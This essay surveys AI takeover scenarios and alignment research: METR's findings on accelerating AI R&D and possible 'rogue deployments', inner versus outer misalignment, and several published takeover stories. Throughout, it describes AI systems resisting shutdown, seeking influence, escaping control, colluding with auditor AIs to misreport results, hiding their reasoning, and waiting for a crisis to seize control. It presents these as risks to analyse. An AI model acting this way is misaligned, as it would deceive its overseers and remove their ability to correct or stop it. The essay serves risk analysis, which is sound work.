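Progress was also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI research comes to depend on this sort of judgment, these weaknesses could slow the loop in which AI improves AI.

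That loop has nevertheless begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

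This counts against part of Byrnes's picture, since he expected language models to remain everyday productivity tools rather than become researchers. It doesn't show that his other kind of AI is impossible. A doubling of speed also doesn't show that the loop is explosive. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, which he now thinks is much more likely, from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. In the toy model, the second claim is roughly that p is above 1.

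Davidson breaks the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first link but is less informative about the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Anthropic's speed-up shows that a shortage of computing power doesn't block all progress, but it could still slow progress later. On the third link, some recent gains came because progress had become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

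The evidence on rivals suggests that no single system has a large lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best public models from closed companies with the best models that anyone can download. On December 3, the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using METR's data, put the lag at about 4.4 months, which meant that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. A lead of that size is commercially useful but would not let a single system defeat everyone else.

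Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be larger than three months. But more than one company has private models. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on risks from the most advanced AI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A gap between private and public models therefore doesn't by itself put one system far ahead of all others. A lead of a few months could still become decisive if growth turned explosive.

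To win from a weak start, an AI must first escape human control, and there is also some evidence that makes this step more plausible. METR judged it plausible that AI agents at the four companies could have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which some of them would keep working without any person knowing about it, and that they might have had a reason to try.

A system that ran unnoticed for a while would still be far from controlling the world. If it began to seize computers or money, it would have to keep them while governments and companies used their own AI to try to take them back. If their AI were only a few months behind, it could help them find and repair many of the weaknesses the attacking system relied on, so the attacker's chances would depend heavily on how much of an advantage those few months gave it.

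## How the story changes with a bad objective or a slow takeover

In the outer-misaligned version of the brain-in-a-box story, the system's goal is the one its developers trained it to pursue, such as "maximise production". The rest of the story stays the same. The system has no reason to leave people the land and water they need if it could use those resources for production.

Clarke and Martin doubt that the source of the bad goal would make any practical difference to how events unfold. A system trained on a bad objective and one that acquired its goal by accident would both seek influence, and either could seize a decisive strategic advantage. People would probably find an accidental goal harder to understand, but the goal would hardly matter to them once the system had taken over.

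Clarke and Martin suggest one possible exception. Early in the system's development, people who understood its goal could "perhaps" threaten or bargain with it. If the AI cared about production, for example, someone could threaten to blow up factories. The exception seems narrow. In a sudden takeover, the system might be both clever enough to make a deal and weak enough to need one for only a very short time. People could also offer a deal without understanding the final goal, since an influence-seeking system would want computers and money whatever it planned to do with them.

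### What the paperclip story was about

The best-known story about a bad objective is the paperclip maximizer. In the popular version, a company puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory, and the AI turns the whole universe into paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this version misses the point. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he said that the people building advanced AI would not be foolish enough to ask it for paperclips. He worried that it is technically difficult to give an AI a particular goal and have it keep that goal, "and so what it does instead is something random". In his original version, the AI's randomly acquired goal happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

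Some people doubt that anything so intelligent would do something so pointless. Yudkowsky asked Harris to imagine that a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would get very good at making paperclips, and they would still grow food and do research. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent. The argument is the same whether the goal came from a bad objective or from an accident in training.

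According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said he meant the paperclip story as an example of inner misalignment. In March 2003 he wrote to a mailing list about a hostile AI devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, but the known passage doesn't explain how it got that goal. Later that year Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that such a goal could come from well-meaning programmers who made a big mistake in designing the AI's goal system, which sounds much more like an outer failure. Yudkowsky believes he described his version in an earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" only in 2019, so people have applied them to the story in hindsight.

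The difference affects how developers can try to prevent a takeover. If the objective is at fault, they can replace "maximise production" with something closer to what people want. That won't help if the system learns a different goal anyway, so someone who knows only the factory version of the paperclip story could spend years improving an objective that the AI never adopts. The CoinRun agent, for example, already had a correct reward and needed more varied training levels instead.

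### Whether the two failures can be separated

A system could easily have both problems. In 2022 some members of the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI company, reviewed published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They sorted the accounts by two technical causes, which roughly correspond to outer and inner misalignment.

They defined specification gaming as a failure in which developers give bad feedback on the actual training data. By their definition, feedback is good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. The other cause, goal misgeneralization, can happen even when all the feedback is good. A system that behaves well only to hide its intentions can still receive good feedback, so deceptive alignment doesn't require specification gaming.

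The team also distinguished catastrophes caused by a misaligned system seeking power from those caused by complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. The review covered work by Christiano, Hubinger, Ngo, Rohin Shah, Soares, Joe Carlsmith, Michael Cohen, Ajeya Cotra and Andrew Critch.

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
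|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith, Christiano (influence-seeking), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of many systems | Christiano (easily measured goals), Critch | No account found | No account found |

Five of the accounts involve both causes, though the team thought they would still work with only one. Clarke and Martin had classified one of the five, Christiano's influence-seeking story, as an inner failure. These classifications are compatible, because Clarke and Martin also noted that the quality of the training objective isn't crucial to that story.

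Under DeepMind's definition, a failure counts as specification gaming if even one example in a huge training set was badly scored. The team acknowledged this as a drawback, since one example would probably make no difference. Real training data surely contain some mistakes, so almost no failure would count as purely inner if the definition were applied strictly. It seems more useful to ask whether bad scoring or an inner failure led to the dangerous goal, and whether fixing the other problem would have prevented it.

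Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the split is a poor guide to building safe AI. In *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems*, Turner (2022) criticised a strategy in which developers write a score that captures what people want very precisely, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that score. Turner argued that writing such a score could be harder than the entire alignment problem, and that nobody needs to do it, because the score's role in training is to shape the network's internal circuits. It doesn't have to describe everything the developers want, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

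In reply, another writer on the Alignment Forum agreed that matching the AI's goal to the objective is neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour, but still thought it helpful to divide the work into two parts. The first is to specify a good reward, and the second is to make sure the system still does well according to that reward in situations unlike its training. Inner misalignment and Soares's "sharp left turn" describe two ways the second part could go wrong.

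Turner's criticism is about how to prevent a takeover, so it doesn't make the brain-in-a-box story less plausible, but it shows that a mismatch between goal and objective isn't dangerous in itself. If developers trained an AI to maximise production and it came to care about people's welfare, it would be inner misaligned, and everyone would be much better off. Byrnes has pointed out that inner alignment can also be undesirable. An AI that learns to value hacking its own reward system has become better at predicting reward, so it is arguably more inner aligned, but nobody wants it to do that. The brain-in-a-box scenario therefore needs a goal that is bad for people as well as accidental.

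### The other stories

Changing the speed of the takeover or the number of systems changes events much more. The table lists Clarke and Martin's seven stories, with both versions of the brain-in-a-box story. Christiano wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story* and both parts of *What failure looks like*. Critch wrote *Flash economy* and *Production Web*, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote the soft-takeoff story.

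| Story | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box, inner version | Fast | One | Inner | A system with an accidental goal becomes superintelligent and takes over. |
| Brain-in-a-box, outer version | Fast | One | Outer | A system that wants what its bad objective rewarded becomes superintelligent and takes over. |
| *Flash economy* | Fast | Many | Outer | Several systems become superintelligent within months, divide up the Earth and use up what people need to live. |
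| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer | People hand over more and more decisions to AI that pursues easily measured goals, and lose most of their control. |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Outer | AI trained to make the world look good eventually seizes the sensors and kills or disempowers everyone. |
| *Production Web* | Slow | Many | Outer | Automated companies maximise output until people run out of essentials such as drinking water. |
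| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner | Widely used AI systems obey while they are weak, then seize control, probably during a crisis. |
| *Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage* | Slow | One | Either | One AI gradually pulls ahead of its rivals until it can defeat them all. |

In the slow outer-misaligned stories, the outcome depends on how bad the objective is. Clarke and Martin compare the objective to a set of camera feeds through which the AI sees the world. Training favours systems that make the feeds look good. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the feeds are so extensive and detailed that killing everyone without it showing would be very hard, and Clarke and Martin think there is maybe a 50:50 chance that the AI leaves some people alone. With fewer cameras, the AI can more easily take control of them. In *Production Web*, the AI isn't trying to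 win human approval, and extinction is the only likely outcome. A somewhat better objective could therefore save many lives in a slow takeover, even if it made little difference in a sudden one.

The soft-takeoff story ends most like the brain-in-a-box story, but AI has already transformed the world by the time one system wins. Its plausibility depends partly on what else speeds up. If AI lets researchers make a century's worth of today's progress in a year, a project with a one-year lead would be a century ahead in today's terms. But if everything sped up equally, including the spread of ideas to rivals, gaining a one-year lead would be as hard as getting a century ahead is now. Clarke and Martin's discussion of the story places the truth between these two cases, because sharing improvements depends on people and institutions that AI can't speed up as much.

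### The same inner failure in many systems

Part 2 of *What failure looks like* is the closest slow counterpart to the inner-misaligned brain-in-a-box story. In this story, companies and governments gradually deploy AI systems across society. The systems have learned goals that arise easily in training, such as "don't get shut down", and seek influence to achieve them. They obey at first because people would otherwise shut them down.

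In Christiano's story, as in the brain-in-a-box story, a system waits until it has a good enough chance of success. A brain in a box improves its chance by becoming much more capable, while in Christiano's story the chance improves because people become more dependent on AI and are then weakened by a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or something similar. A few automated systems fail, their failures make the situation worse, and more systems go wrong. Afterwards people are left with influence-seeking systems they can't get rid of. All this can happen before any intelligence explosion.

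When there are several AIs, one that rebels alone would probably lose, so each needs some idea of when the others will act. Martin suggests that the crisis could also serve as an obvious moment for all of them to strike. They could take over with less individual ability if they had learned similar goals or were good at cooperating.

Clarke and Martin expect the point of no return to come earlier here than in the slow outer-misaligned stories. AI whose objective depends on how things look to people has to keep them looking good while it takes control, which requires more sophistication. Influence-seeking systems only have to stop people from taking control back. Their takeover might also be more violent, although a fight over sensors could look much the same to the people who lose it.

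Some researchers think all this assumes too much. In the comments on DeepMind's classification, one critic pointed out that training AI on human approval already rewards it for deceiving the people giving it. Christiano's story about easily measured goals can therefore end in disaster without a hidden goal or any plan to seize power. One of the classification's authors replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone find solutions. The same author gave a personal guess that if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, the odds were about 20 to 1 that explicit deception would be involved. An outer-misaligned AI could also deceive people, so this guess is little evidence of how often the cause would be inner misalignment.

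Clarke and Martin described Carlsmith as elaborating part 2 of *What failure looks like*. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI breaks the argument for catastrophe into six claims and puts its probability at about 5% by 2070, which he would adjust upwards a little. Shah commented that the report's analysis applied to all seven stories. The reply on behalf of the post accepted this for most of them but excluded the brain-in-a-box stories, because many of the corrective measures in the report would have no time to work. Shah answered that Carlsmith had declined to assume a very fast takeoff, which is different from assuming that there won't be one. Carlsmith then confirmed that he had meant to cover fast and slow takeoffs, one system or many, and both kinds of misalignment. His 5% was therefore meant to include the brain-in-a-box scenario, and adding a separate probability for it would count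 it twice.

### Why people would keep using dangerous AI

A slow takeover gives people years to notice that something is wrong, so a slow story has to explain why they don't stop. Martin's answer is competitive pressure. Companies want profits and governments want military power. People getting rich from AI have the money and motive to weaken regulation. It may also be unclear whether things are going badly, because life could be improving in ways that are easy to measure.

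He compares AI to nuclear weapons and to climate change. Countries did not use nuclear weapons in every war where doing so might have given them a temporary advantage, which suggests that people can restrain themselves when a technology is dangerous enough. But emissions continued even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s. AI would resemble nuclear weapons more closely if a smaller disaster had already happened, if harm quickly followed a bad decision, and if everyone knew in advance that deployment would be catastrophic. Most of the slow stories look much more like climate change, because a few people profit early and the harm reaches everyone later.

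Warning shots make continued deployment harder to explain. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a factory AI colludes with the AI auditors to report excellent results that brought in no revenue. People fix each problem like this as they catch it, but they don't reconsider the approach. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, the warnings are more alarming because power-seeking systems may openly try to take control, so the pressure to keep deploying AI has to be stronger to explain why people carry on.

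There might be no such warnings even in a slow takeover. If the factory AI and the auditor AI both plan far enough ahead, they will predict that people would probably catch them, and wait. Small disasters could also make things worse instead of alerting people. An AI adviser that misled a government might leave that government less trusted and less able to respond to the next problem.

A sudden takeover doesn't require strong competition or ignored warnings, because it doesn't depend on people continuing to use a dangerous system for years.

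### Fixes that work for a while

Clarke and Martin use "hackability" to mean how far people can correct AI misbehaviour with a series of short-term fixes, such as better monitoring or changes to the reward. Martin argues that medium hackability is the most dangerous in a slow takeover. If fixes always work, people eventually get safe AI. If they never work, many early accidents that nobody can repair will hopefully persuade people to stop. But if fixes work on weaker systems and fail on stronger ones, people will gain confidence and hand over more power before the fixes stop working. The delay also gives inner-misaligned systems more time to arise.

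Martin thought outer misalignment was probably in this middle range, because training AI to satisfy human judges works well until the AI can fool them. He was less sure about inner misalignment. Anthropic's further training of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks is a small example of a partial fix, since it improved the model's behaviour mainly in conversation.

Martin considers hackability irrelevant in the sudden story because there is no time to fix anything. That is right once the jump has begun, but if the system already has its goal before then, earlier fixes could matter, and they could do harm. Yudkowsky has sketched a takeover in which developers stop six attempts by their AI to learn to hide its thoughts, but miss the seventh. Their fixes removed only the attempts they could see. So if an accidental goal forms early, the developers of a brain in a box could be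 falsely reassured for a short time before the jump, much as developers are in the slow stories.

### Three stories from 2025

Three prominent works from 2025 show how later writers have combined these assumptions. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a fast story with mainly inner misalignment, but it includes the competition and the ignored warning found in the slow stories. A fictional American company automates its own AI research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. Its AI learns goals that differ from the rules the company tried to teach it. A Chinese rival is only months behind, and in one of the two endings the company's leaders see evidence of misalignment and continue because they fear losing the race. The American AI later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, so the takeover isn't entirely the work of one system.

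*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is closer to the original scenario. Robert Wiblin summarises its thesis as the claim that anyone who builds something vastly smarter than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, will probably cause human extinction. The book illustrates this with a story about Sable, a single AI that acquires unintended goals in training. Sable escapes, secretly gathers resources and uses an engineered disease to make people dependent on its help. It becomes superintelligent only after gaining a great deal of power, whereas in Clarke and Martin's version the intelligence explosion comes first. Sable therefore needs less ability at the start than their AI does, but it has to stay hidden for longer.

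*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow loss of control involving many AI systems, like part 1 of *What failure looks like*. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people lose their leverage, even without a sudden jump or a coordinated attempt to seize power. This scenario doesn't fit neatly under either kind of misalignment, because every AI system could be doing what its owner asked. Solving inner alignment would remove the hidden goals from *AI 2027* and the Sable story, but people could still lose control this way.
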